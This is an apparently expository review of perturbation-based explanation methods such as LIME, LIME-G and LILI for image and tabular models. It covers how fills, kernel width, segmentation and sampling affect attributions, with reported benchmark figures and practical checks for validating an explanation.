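Researchers already explain models that take both pictures and text by removing parts of the input, but measurements of missingness bias in these models are harder to find. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) evaluates attributions for vision-language models by replacing image regions with a blurred copy and question words with a padding token. Blur is the fill that left the pictures recognisable to Jain and colleagues, so a region may look unimportant in such a test because its content is still there.

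### Generated fills: LIME-G

If filled pictures are a problem because they look unnatural, an obvious remedy is to fill the gaps with something natural. Inpainting models fill holes in a picture with generated content that matches the surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* replaced LIME's grey fill with the output of one such model, DeepFill. The resulting method, LIME-G, is otherwise the same as LIME.

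The paper illustrates this need with a photograph of a freight car, which ResNet-50 recognised with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out superpixels in the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. In a larger test, about 20.5% of 100,000 grey LIME copies made from 200 pictures got one of just three labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom. With generated fills instead of grey ones, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

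Near-zero scores are a problem for the fit as well as the interpretation. For a photograph of a kuvasz, a large white dog, the grey copies scored close to zero whatever the mask removed, so there was almost no variation in score to fit, and the heat map looked random. The generated copies mostly scored high except when the mask removed the dog's eye, and their heat maps consistently highlighted the eye.

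LIME-G's measured improvements over LIME are modest. In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a box around the highest attributions counted as an error if it overlapped too little with a hand-drawn box around the object. The error rate was 28.05% with LIME and 26.55% with LIME-G, a difference of 30 photographs. Using the whole picture as the box gives an error rate of about 39%. LIME-G also did better in a deletion test on both ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes, but it was level with LIME on a third measure, the saliency score described below.

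Generated fills helped more when the method covered one patch at a time. When the covered patch, a square of 53 by 53 pixels, lay entirely outside the object's bounding box, the score changed by an average of 0.09 with a grey fill and 0.04 with a generated one. The remaining 0.04 may be a real effect of the background or a flaw in the fill.

DeepFill also fills some gaps better than others. It removed birds from photographs convincingly, but when it filled in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. LIME's random masks require it to do both tasks, often in the same altered copy of an image.

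### LILI

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, asked whether a newer generator would do better. They first tried to fix LIME with simple fills, testing eight on a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "Band Aid". The fills were black, three mean colours (of the superpixel, the whole image and the neighbouring superpixels) and four medians (of the pixels along the image border, the superpixels along the border, the neighbours' mean colours and all the superpixels' mean colours). LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them. Even a flat colour that looks nothing like the plaster can reveal the object by its shape.

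LILI fills the gaps left by removed parts of an image with LaMa, an inpainting model with 27 million parameters. LaMa uses Fourier transforms so that every part of the fill can depend on the entire picture. LILI also enlarges each gap by a few pixels, because LaMa had restored some of the objects it was supposed to remove.

Lindl and colleagues compared LIME, LIME-G and LILI on InceptionV3. They measured the realism of the altered pictures with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations that two sets of pictures produce in a late layer of a network. The FID is zero if both sets of activations have the same mean and covariance. They used 10,000 real photographs and five altered copies of each.

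To measure the quality of an explanation, they used the saliency score. It crops the picture to the smallest rectangle containing the highest attributions, enlarges the crop, and runs the classifier on it:

$$s=\ln\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr)-\ln f$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the picture's area and $f$ is the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. A crop covering a fifth of the picture with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.5, and the best possible score is about −3. For each of 100 photographs, they kept the lowest score over 20 thresholds for what counts as a high attribution.

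| | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | Mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
| FID | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean saliency score, gaps not enlarged | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Gaps enlarged by 3 pixels | – | −1.699 | −1.816 |
| Gaps enlarged by 5 pixels | – | −1.647 | −1.733 |
| Gaps enlarged by 8 pixels | – | −1.744 | −1.692 |
| Agreement between runs (Kendall's W) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
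| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

LILI's best saliency score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, which corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. That is a real gain if it holds up, but scores varied widely across the 100 photographs, and enlarging the gaps by 3 pixels was the best of four settings tried on those same photographs. With gaps enlarged by 8 pixels, LIME-G scored lower (better) than LILI, despite LILI's newer generator.

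LIME-G's fills surprisingly scored as less realistic on FID than flat patches of colour. This may be partly because Lindl and colleagues used a different implementation of DeepFill from the one in the original paper. LIME's masks also leave large holes scattered across the picture, so DeepFill has little intact background to copy from.

Lindl and colleagues made ten explanations of each photograph and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings of the top ten superpixels agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. LIME was the most consistent method, whereas in the earlier paper LIME-G was more consistent than LIME. The two tests used different classifiers, fixed fills, similarity measures and numbers of copies, so either result may depend on the set-up. Results in the earlier paper also varied with the picture. LIME-G was more consistent on scenes, close-ups and tiny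 objects, and LIME on birds and medium-sized objects.

Lindl and colleagues suggest that generated fills vary more because the content of a gap depends on which other superpixels are missing, whereas LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour. But consistent attributions are not necessarily accurate. For example, a mean-colour fill that hides nothing will give the plaster a low attribution in every run.

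LILI takes almost three times as long as LIME, but 12 seconds on a modern graphics card is acceptable for most purposes. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa partly because diffusion models, which generate more realistic pictures, would need much more computation to produce 1,000 fills.

### When the generator puts the object back

A good generator can restore what the mask removed, which is the strongest argument against generated fills. In one photograph, the mask covered the superpixels containing three rose hips but left slivers of red just outside their edges. LaMa used these slivers to paint the rose hips back in. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the fruit would appear irrelevant in an explanation based on such copies. Enlarging the masked area by 8 pixels hid the slivers, and the confidence dropped sharply.

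Enlarging the gaps removes parts of the neighbouring superpixels. For a square superpixel 40 pixels wide, an extra 8 pixels on every side increases the removed area from 1,600 to 3,136 pixels, almost half of which belongs to the neighbours. Their content then affects this superpixel's coefficient, which may be why LILI's saliency score was worse at 8 pixels than at 3.

The FID does not measure whether a generator has restored the objects that were removed. A generator that reproduced every photograph perfectly would have an FID of zero, the best possible value, but it would also make every attribution zero. LILI's FID of 6.7 therefore shows that its copies look natural to the network, but it does not show that anything important is missing from them.

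Restoration can also be correct behaviour for a generator and still mislead the user. Suppose a classifier looks only at the left half of a symmetrical road sign, and scores 1 if that half is visible and 0 if not. With a fixed grey fill and equal weights, LIME gives the left half a coefficient of 1 and the right half 0, which is exactly how the classifier works. Now suppose a generator can complete either half from the other, and paints an empty wall if both are missing:

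| Left, right | Score with grey fill | Score with generated fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the generated fill, the average score is 1 when the left half is present and 0.5 when it is absent, and the same is true of the right half. Both halves therefore get a coefficient of 0.5, although the classifier never uses the right half.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace this kind of disagreement to two definitions of absence. One replaces the hidden features with reference values, regardless of the visible features. The other, from Covert and colleagues, averages over the likely values of the hidden features given the visible ones. The two agree only if the features are independent. A grey fill follows the first definition and a generator approximates the second, so switching between them changes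 what the explanation measures as well as how realistic the altered copies are.

The first definition suits someone who wants to know which pixels a classifier's calculation depends on, as long as the fill doesn't disturb the network too much. The second is better for finding which parts of a picture carry information that the rest does not. Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledged that their method gives a patch a high attribution only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

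Using a generator also assumes that its training data resemble the image being explained. LaMa was trained on pictures of places and faces, so there is no reason to expect it to fill in an X-ray plausibly. A generator can also add things that were never in the picture, such as DeepFill's beaks, and the surrogate will attribute their effect to the removed patch. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* responds to the concern about explaining one black box with another by pointing out that users can look at the fills. Doing so is useful for LIME too. Looking at a few dozen altered copies would reveal the restored rose hips, but probably not a subtler bias, such as filling in common objects more often than rare ones.

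### How noise compares with other fills

None of Lindl and colleagues' eight fixed fills is noise, and *GLIME* does not list noise among LIME's common fills. No published study seems to compare Gaussian noise with other fills inside LIME, so the evidence has to come from tests of Gaussian noise on its own or in other methods.

The paper that introduced LIME-G reports how often Inception-v3 still named the right species after the birds in 1,000 photographs were covered with each of four fills.

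| Fill | Correct label |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Noise has the lowest figure even though it leaves the bird's outline visible, whereas the generated fill usually leaves no bird at all. The low figure therefore may not mean that noise removes the bird most thoroughly. The 8.9% for generated fills presumably reflects clues in the background and any traces that DeepFill left behind. If some of it comes from the background, noise over the bird may have stopped the network from using the intact background, which is missingness bias again. Jain and colleagues' finding that randomly coloured pixels were about as disruptive as black ones fits this reading.

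A comparison in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* comes closest to LIME because it evaluates complete explanations. The paper's method replaces one patch of 8 by 8 pixels at a time with samples from a network trained on the classifier's training pictures. On 5,000 photographs, these samples gave better results in a deletion test than noise, black, the patch's mean colour or the conditional Gaussian. A replacement that works badly for one small patch could do more harm in LIME, where it covers half the picture, but this has not been measured.

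## Why explanations change between runs and settings

A user who runs LIME twice on the same prediction can get two different explanations. Knab and colleagues count this instability among LIME's five main problems and point out that the user cannot tell whether LIME or the model caused the difference. The usual causes are the random masks, the kernel width, the segmentation and small changes in the input. A remedy for one often has no effect on the others.

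### Random masks

If two runs differ only in their random masks, any disagreement between them is sampling error. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph that InceptionV3 labelled "Bernese mountain dog". Explanation time grew in proportion to the number of altered copies, and a 20-second limit allowed only about 100. Three runs with 100 copies each picked out noticeably different patches as the strongest evidence for and against the label.

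A rough formula gives the size of this error. Suppose $s$ is the standard deviation of the part of the scores that the linear fit cannot explain. With fair-coin masks, equal weights and no ridge penalty, each coefficient has a standard error of about

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n-d-1}}$$

for $n$ copies and $d$ superpixels. With $s=0.2$ and 60 superpixels, this is 0.013 for 1,000 copies but 0.064 for 100. In the second case, a patch with a true coefficient of 0.05 will often rank above one with 0.1.

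Zhao and colleagues also explained house-price predictions from tabular data 200 times at each setting and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was very low with few perturbed copies and rose quickly as they added more. They considered the disagreement a problem below about 200 copies. LIME's rankings for photographs did not agree perfectly in Lindl and colleagues' test either.

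### Kernel width

Changing the kernel width changes the values that the coefficients approach as the number of perturbed copies grows, so adding copies does not remove the difference. To measure this effect, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths and explained the same case with both widths in each pair. They used about 1,000 copies per explanation to keep sampling error small. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths, then reported the median of these ratios. The median can be used to rank methods by their sensitivity to kernel width, but it depends on the scale of the coefficients and the range of widths, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular explanation is reliable.

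A very narrow kernel causes a more drastic failure. At ν = 0.05, a copy with half its superpixels missing has a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2}{2\times0.05^2}\right)\approx 3.5\times10^{-8}$$

The table shows what happens to a picture with 60 superpixels, 1,000 copies and the default ridge penalty of 1.

| Kernel width ν | Weight of a copy missing half its patches | Combined weight of the 1,000 copies | Share of a coefficient left after the penalty |
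|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | about 500 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | about 25 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.000000035 | about 0.03 | under 1% |

At ν = 0.05, about two-thirds of the total weight comes from the about seven copies that keep at least 40 patches. The total weight is only 0.03, so the penalty, which was negligible when the total was 500, now dominates and pulls every coefficient towards zero.

The remaining values are also misleading. Suppose one patch adds 0.6 to the score and the other 59 add nothing. The expected coefficients are then about 0.006 for the patch that matters and 0.002 for each of the others. The irrelevant patches get nonzero coefficients because the unaltered picture has a weight of 1, about thirty times as much as all the altered copies together. The fit therefore mostly compares the unaltered picture with altered copies, from which every patch is missing about equally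 often. The user sees a faint, nearly uniform map, and so few copies have much weight that an irrelevant patch can rank near the top by chance.

### Segmentation

The explanation also changes with how the image is segmented. Rashid and colleagues divided an image of a hyena into 50 to 200 superpixels, and the heat map changed with the number of superpixels. Random masks cannot account for much of that change, because each heat map was an average of ten runs.

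The boundaries of the superpixels matter as well as their number. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) uses pictures of skin lesions. In one, LIME's automatic segmentation divided the lesion into only two superpixels and the surrounding skin into much smaller ones, so the explanation was coarsest where a doctor would want detail. In another, the lesion varied in colour and some superpixels contained both lesion and healthy skin, so no coefficient could separate the effects of the two.

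LIMEcraft lets the user draw or upload an outline of an object and choose how many superpixels to create inside and outside it. Participants in a 20-person study rated LIMEcraft's superpixel boundaries higher than LIME's. However, the explanation depends on who drew the outline, and Hryniewska and colleagues warn that a person who overlooks a lesion will not mark it.

### Small changes to the input

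Noise too faint to affect a prediction should not change its explanation much. According to Hryniewska and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested this by adding Gaussian noise to an input image and measuring how much the explanation changed. They found methods that alter the input, including LIME, especially unstable. Hryniewska and colleagues attribute the instability to the automatic segmentation. Noise changes the colours of neighbouring pixels, which shifts the superpixel boundaries and therefore the areas that LIME highlights.

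The LIMEcraft paper compared its method with LIME on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.07% accuracy. The test added noise of increasing strength to images of the digit 7, clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and compared the explanations by Euclidean distance. Both methods used the same segmentation algorithm, but LIMEcraft also had a hand-drawn outline of the digit that stayed fixed as the noise increased. The two methods gave similar results with little or no noise, but LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's when the noise was strong.

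This supports the idea that moving boundaries cause part of the instability, but the test covered only ten images. Strong noise is also not a small change to these images. The digits have black backgrounds, so clipping removes the negative half of the noise, and the positive half brightens the background by about 0.4σ on average. If this changes the network's score, the explanation should change too. A fair test would report the score next to each explanation and repeat the explanation of the clean image to show how much of the distance comes from the random masks.

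For tabular data, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, used real neighbours instead of noise. They compared each row's explanation with those of its two nearest rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of coefficients are proportional. LIME averaged 0.98 on a dataset of Ames house sales but 0.65 on a dataset of digits. Real neighbours are at least plausible inputs, but they can lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, and then their explanations should differ.

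C-LIME is one of the few methods with a proven limit on how much its explanations can change in this way, but the limit applies to numerical inputs with a fixed noise scale and does not cover changes in image segmentation.

### Remedies that change the sampling

The simplest way to reduce the variation from random masks is to use more copies. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a hypothesis test to decide how many copies are enough. When it selects features, it checks whether the leading candidate leads the next by more than sampling error could explain. If not, it draws more copies and tests again.

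The number of copies needed depends on how close the candidates are. Suppose two patches have coefficients of 0.20 and 0.17, each with a standard error of 0.013. The standard error of the difference is about 0.018, so the gap of 0.03 is 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to about 1,400 would settle the order. A gap of 0.003 would need about 140,000 copies for the same certainty, and no number would be enough for a true tie. A program therefore needs an upper limit on copies, and reporting two such patches as equally important is more honest than continuing to sample. Slack and colleagues (2020), whose method Zhao and colleagues mention, instead choose the number of copies using credible intervals, the ranges that probably contain each coefficient.

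GLIME addresses the narrow kernel. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes it as building the proximity weights into the sampling distribution. LIME draws masks and then gives most of them little weight, whereas GLIME draws masks from the already weighted distribution and counts them equally. With unlimited copies and no penalty, both methods produce the same coefficients.

In the example with 60 superpixels and ν = 0.05, direct sampling would draw masks with about 20 missing patches, all at full weight. The 1,000 copies would then have a combined weight of 1,000 instead of 0.03, and the ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients by less than 1%. (Even this narrow kernel favours copies that lack a third of the picture, because there are vastly more ways to remove 20 patches than to remove two.)

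With the Euclidean distance between masks and the kernel $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, the combination of a fair coin and the weights is simply a biased coin that removes each patch with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\sigma^2}}$$

The chance that a given patch is removed is 27% for σ = 1 and 1.8% for σ = 0.5, and the latter amounts to about one patch in each copy of 60. For σ = 0.25 it is about one in nine million, so practically every copy would be the intact picture, leaving nothing to fit. Direct sampling requires no extra queries at a given width, but it does not help when the width is far too small. Changing the width requires new queries, whereas LIME can reweight its old copies.

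Khadka and colleagues compared GLIME with LIME on 18 models for tabular data. To test stability, they added a little noise to a row and used the Jaccard index to compare the top five features before and after. The index averaged 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. Both had an average R² of 0.502, which is unsurprising because they are meant to estimate the same coefficients.

Rashid and colleagues proposed a remedy, stratified masks, which make lightly and heavily damaged copies equally common. Their evidence doesn't show whether this makes runs agree more, because they averaged their results over ten runs and did not report how well the runs agreed. Their measure of a clear explanation, the standard deviation of the coefficients divided by their mean, can be high even for noise, because the mean of pure noise is close to zero. Stratified and fair-coin masks produced similar explanations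 when fair-coin masks already gave a good range of scores.

### Priors and tuned kernels

Zhao and colleagues reduce the effect of both the masks and the kernel by adding outside information. BayLIME starts with a prior estimate $\mu_0$ of each coefficient and combines it with the estimate $\hat\beta$ from the altered copies. For a single standardised feature, and copies that all have weight $w$, the result is

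$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\lambda$ measures confidence in the prior, and $\alpha$ is larger when a linear formula fits the scores better. If $\mu_0$ is zero, this is ridge regression with a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$. This also explains the narrow-kernel failure, since the second term vanishes when $w$ is tiny and only the prior of zero remains.

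With $\lambda/\alpha=200$, $w=0.5$ and 100 copies, the prior has 80% of the weight in the explanation. The rankings then agree well between runs because the prior is the same each time. Adding copies can at first reduce this agreement, because the variance of the combined estimate is proportional to $n/(n+k)^2$, where $n$ is the number of copies and $k=\lambda/(\alpha w)$. This variance rises until $n=k$ as the constant prior loses weight, then falls as the sampling error shrinks. Zhao and colleagues observed this dip in agreement in their experiments.

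An arbitrary prior would also increase agreement, so the improved stability is not evidence that the explanations are better. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make BayLIME "consistently and robustly bad". In their stability tests, the prior was the average of earlier LIME explanations for similar cases, so it would carry over any systematic errors in LIME.

A test with known answers is more informative. It used two traffic-sign classifiers with a backdoor, meaning that someone had trained them to misclassify images containing a small pattern. The pattern is therefore the true cause of the wrong prediction. The prior was the output of NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct such patterns, and the test measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with the true one.

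| Method | Overlap, BadNet classifier | Overlap, TrojanAttack classifier |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME does slightly better than LIME on both classifiers. In the BadNet example that Zhao and colleagues show, the prior missed the pattern but lay very close to it, which may be why it still helped. Grad-CAM can also supply a good prior, but it needs access to the network's internals, so BayLIME then can't explain a model that accepts only queries.

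OptiLIME, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed in 2020, tunes the kernel width automatically. A narrower kernel usually lets a linear formula fit better but makes the coefficients less stable. The user sets a target R² for the surrogate, and OptiLIME looks for the width that gives the most stable coefficients at that level. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new width to try from the results so far. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list computing time as its main drawback. The R² target also needs care, because a narrow kernel can leave so few effective copies that the fit matches them almost perfectly by chance.

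### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The gains reported for the newest methods come from their inventors' own tests, nearly all on tabular data. ABLE, by Khadka and colleagues, looks for the decision boundary near the row it is explaining:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the row to get 150 nearby points, none further away than 0.2 in standardised units.
2. From each point, search for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, a technique known as an adversarial attack.
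3. From the flipped point, search for the smallest change that restores the original prediction.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 points from steps 2 and 3, which lie in pairs on either side of the boundary.

The tests used six datasets and three kinds of neural network. The figures below are averages, except the times, which are ranges across the three kinds of network.

| Method | R² | Top-five agreement after noise | Seconds per explanation |
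|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.11–0.21 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.15–0.25 |
| ABLE, single-step attack | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.12–0.48 |
| ABLE, iterative attack | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, query-only attack | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |

The R² column exaggerates ABLE's lead because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on points from that method's own neighbourhood. ABLE's neighbourhood has a radius of only 0.2, and almost any smooth model is close to linear in a region that small. LIME had to fit points from a much wider region.

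Single-step ABLE was more stable than GLIME on only six of the 18 models and less stable on 11. Its higher average comes from one network, trained on forest-cover data, where it scored 1.000 and GLIME scored 0.273. Without that network, the two methods average about the same. One of the datasets has only six features, so any two lists of five features share at least four, and the stability index for that dataset cannot fall below 0.67.

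Khadka and colleagues say the single-step version of ABLE needs only 300 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME, but that figure appears to include only the points used in the fit. The attacks need further computation, and the single-step and iterative ones require gradients. ABLE, like Laugel and colleagues' Local Surrogate, mainly describes how the decision would flip.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies and convert it into a small neural network with the same splits. They then replace each abrupt threshold with a smooth curve and train the network further to match the model's scores. The table shows results for four of their eight datasets. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same row.

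| Dataset | Similarity, linear | Similarity, neural tree | R², linear | R², neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.973 | 0.297 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.816 | 0.243 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.321 | 0.518 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.713 |

The neural tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets and a lower similarity on all eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs could help a user discover a more faithful explanation. That is optimistic, because a user with several different explanations cannot know which is best. Part of the gain in R² may also come from the tree's flexibility alone, if they measured R² on the same copies they used to fit the surrogate.

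Cosine similarity can also stay high when the ranking of features changes. If one run assigns three features coefficients of 1, 0.05 and 0.04 and the next assigns 1, 0.04 and 0.05, the similarity is 0.9999 even though the second and third features have swapped ranks.

*Regional Explanations* avoids fitting a surrogate for each case. Its method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each prediction becomes when a model has to do without a given feature. It groups cases with similar results, and the group's average becomes the explanation for every case in it. The simplest test used six independent features and the rule

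$$f=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0\end{cases}$$

For each case, the test checked whether the two features in the active formula ranked highest, excluding $X_6$. R-LOCO identified 97% of these features and LIME 53%, while choosing two of the four features at random would identify 50%. On a harder rule with interactions, the figures were 67% and 44%. These rules suit R-LOCO, which looks for regions with separate formulas. R-LOCO also needs a dataset and, in its standard form, an extra model for each feature. Its explanations do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and all cases in the same group get the same explanation.

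### Repeatable but wrong

The same rule shows that an explanation can be stable and still wrong. With a very wide kernel and unlimited copies, a linear surrogate gives $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ a coefficient of 0.5 each, because each of them affects the score in half of the copies. Every run gives this answer, even for a case with $X_6=-0.5$, where $X_3$ and $X_4$ have no effect. Using more copies makes the coefficients vary less between runs but does not correct this error.

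Fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes every run of LIME identical but doesn't make the explanation more accurate. DLIME, a variant of LIME, replaces random sampling with a fixed choice of training rows, so it also gives the same explanation each time, whether or not those rows represent the model's behaviour near the case being explained.

Stability measures also cannot detect a bad fill, since a mean-colour fill gives a plain patch a coefficient near zero in every run.

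The linear surrogate had the same problem on California Housing. Its explanations had a similarity of 0.999 between runs, but its R² was 0.297, so it missed about 70% of the variation in the model's scores. Checking only whether the explanations stayed the same would not have revealed this poor fit.

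## Checking an explanation before relying on it

LIME produces coefficients for any model and any image, even when those coefficients are meaningless. The checks below are ordered from the least work to the most. If an early check fails, the user should fix the problem before continuing, because later results would be hard to interpret.

### Fit and repeatability

The LIME library reports a weighted R² with every explanation, so users can check the fit without extra computation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies of the input and showing the estimate to the user. There is no agreed threshold for R², but if it is low, the coefficients describe the model poorly.

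R² overstates the surrogate's accuracy when it is fitted to few perturbed copies. If the scores were pure noise, an equally weighted fit with $d$ superpixels and $n$ copies would have an R² of about $d/(n-1)$. For 60 superpixels, that is 0.06 with 1,000 copies but 0.61 with 100. Testing the surrogate on a few hundred fresh copies avoids this problem because a useless surrogate would then have an R² of around zero or below.

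R² is easier to interpret alongside the spread of the model's scores for the altered copies and the surrogate's value for the original picture. If every altered copy scores between 0 and 0.02, even an R² of 0.9 describes differences too small to matter. If the model scores the original picture at 0.9 and the surrogate gives 0.2, the prediction probably depends on several patches together, as with the shape detector.

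The next check is to repeat the explanation about ten times with new random seeds, keeping the superpixels, fill and kernel width fixed. The explanation fails if a coefficient changes sign between runs or a top-ranked patch drops out of the top five. Quadrupling the number of copies in each run should roughly halve the spread of the coefficients between runs. If it doesn't, something other than the masks is varying, such as the model's scores for the same input. Averaging the ten runs is about as precise as one run with ten times as many copies, so the extra queries also improve the estimate.

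### Changing the fill

Running the model on an image containing only the fill is a useful check before comparing fills. Ideally, the model would give every class nearly the same output. If it instead predicts "crossword puzzle" with 80% probability, for example, the fill is not neutral. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that networks confidently predicted some class for most of the fills tested this way.

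The user then repeats the explanation with several fills and, for noise, several values of σ. In an invented example, a network labels a photograph with 40 superpixels "kingfisher" with probability 0.92. The user does ten runs with a grey fill and ten with fresh Gaussian noise whose mean is the same grey. Each average coefficient then has a standard error of about 0.01.

| Superpixel | Grey | Noise, σ = 0.05 | Noise, σ = 0.2 |
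|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Head | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Beak | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Wing | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Branch | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Highest of the others | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The water ranks first with the grey fill and fifth with the stronger noise. Its coefficient changes by 0.25, far too much for the random masks to explain. The average colour can't explain it either, because all three fills share the same average, and a linear model would give matching coefficients for all three. So the network must respond to the flatness of the grey or to the grain of the noise. A flat grey area might look like a road, which would exaggerate the water's importance. The grain might instead look like ripples, so the filled region would still resemble water and the coefficient would understate the water's importance.

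Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for investigating such disagreements. The user first confirms that both explanations concern the same score and the same features, then compares how each represents absence, and finally checks the sampling error against a larger run. The explanations contradict each other only if all of these match. In the kingfisher example the fills differ, so one coefficient compares water with flat grey and the other with grain.

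The user may conclude that the head matters more than the beak, wing or branch, since it ranks above them in every column. The table does not show whether the network relies on the water, and averaging the columns would hide the problem. The user could find out with a few more queries, by replacing the water with sand, grass or tarmac from other photographs and leaving the rest of the image intact. If the score stays near 0.92, the grey fill created most of the water's coefficient. If it falls to about 0.6 each time, the water matters and the noise masked its effect.

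### Planting a feature with known importance

To check whether an explanation is right, the user needs a feature whose importance is already known, because comparing explanations with each other cannot show this.

The easiest check is to alter the score rather than the picture. The user writes a small program that passes each query to the model and adds 0.2 to the "kingfisher" score whenever one chosen superpixel is present. The explanation of two summed models is the sum of their explanations, so if the same masks are used, the chosen superpixel's weight should rise by almost exactly 0.2 and the other weights should stay the same. If a different superpixel's weight rises by 0.2, the program's superpixel numbering is wrong. If no weight does, the program is probably explaining the wrong class. This check catches programming errors but doesn't test the fill, because the added score depends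 only on the mask.

A more demanding test is to put a real cue into the training data. For example, someone could paste a small yellow square into most training pictures of one class, train a network on them, and confirm that adding the square to a new picture changes the prediction. The explanation of that prediction should rank the square first. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text by Bastings and colleagues, who plant words as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether the explanation ranks them near the top.

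LIME would fail this test with its default mean-colour fill if the square were uniform and formed its own superpixel, because the fill would leave the square unchanged. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a bright square is easier to find than most real cues and the network with the planted cue is not the one in use.

### The 2016 tests of LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME against known answers. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 product reviews, once for books and once for DVDs. They limited each model to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words each prediction used. LIME's ten-word explanations of the 400 test reviews recovered more than 90% of these words on average.

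The test measured recall, which doesn't penalize false alarms. If a classifier used four words to make a prediction, a ten-word explanation could include all four and score 100% despite listing six irrelevant words. The test also didn't check the order or size of the coefficients. And it avoided the hardest problem with images, which is choosing what to put in place of a removed part. These classifiers only use which words occur in a review, so deleting a word still leaves a valid input.

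In a second test, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user choosing between two random forests. They added ten artificial features that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They looked for pairs of forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. The simulated user distrusted predictions that depended on the artificial features, and picked the better forest more often with LIME than with explanations produced by greedily deleting words.

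Real people did well at a similar task, choosing between two newsgroup classifiers. The one that relied on "Posting" was 94.0% accurate on the original test messages but only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages. A cleaned-up version was 88.6% and 69.0% accurate on the same two sets. Anyone going by the usual test accuracy would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the new pages, but most crowd workers who saw explanations of six messages chose correctly. Greedy explanations also helped workers choose correctly, though less often than LIME's.

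In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier had mislabelled two of the ten, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

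| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

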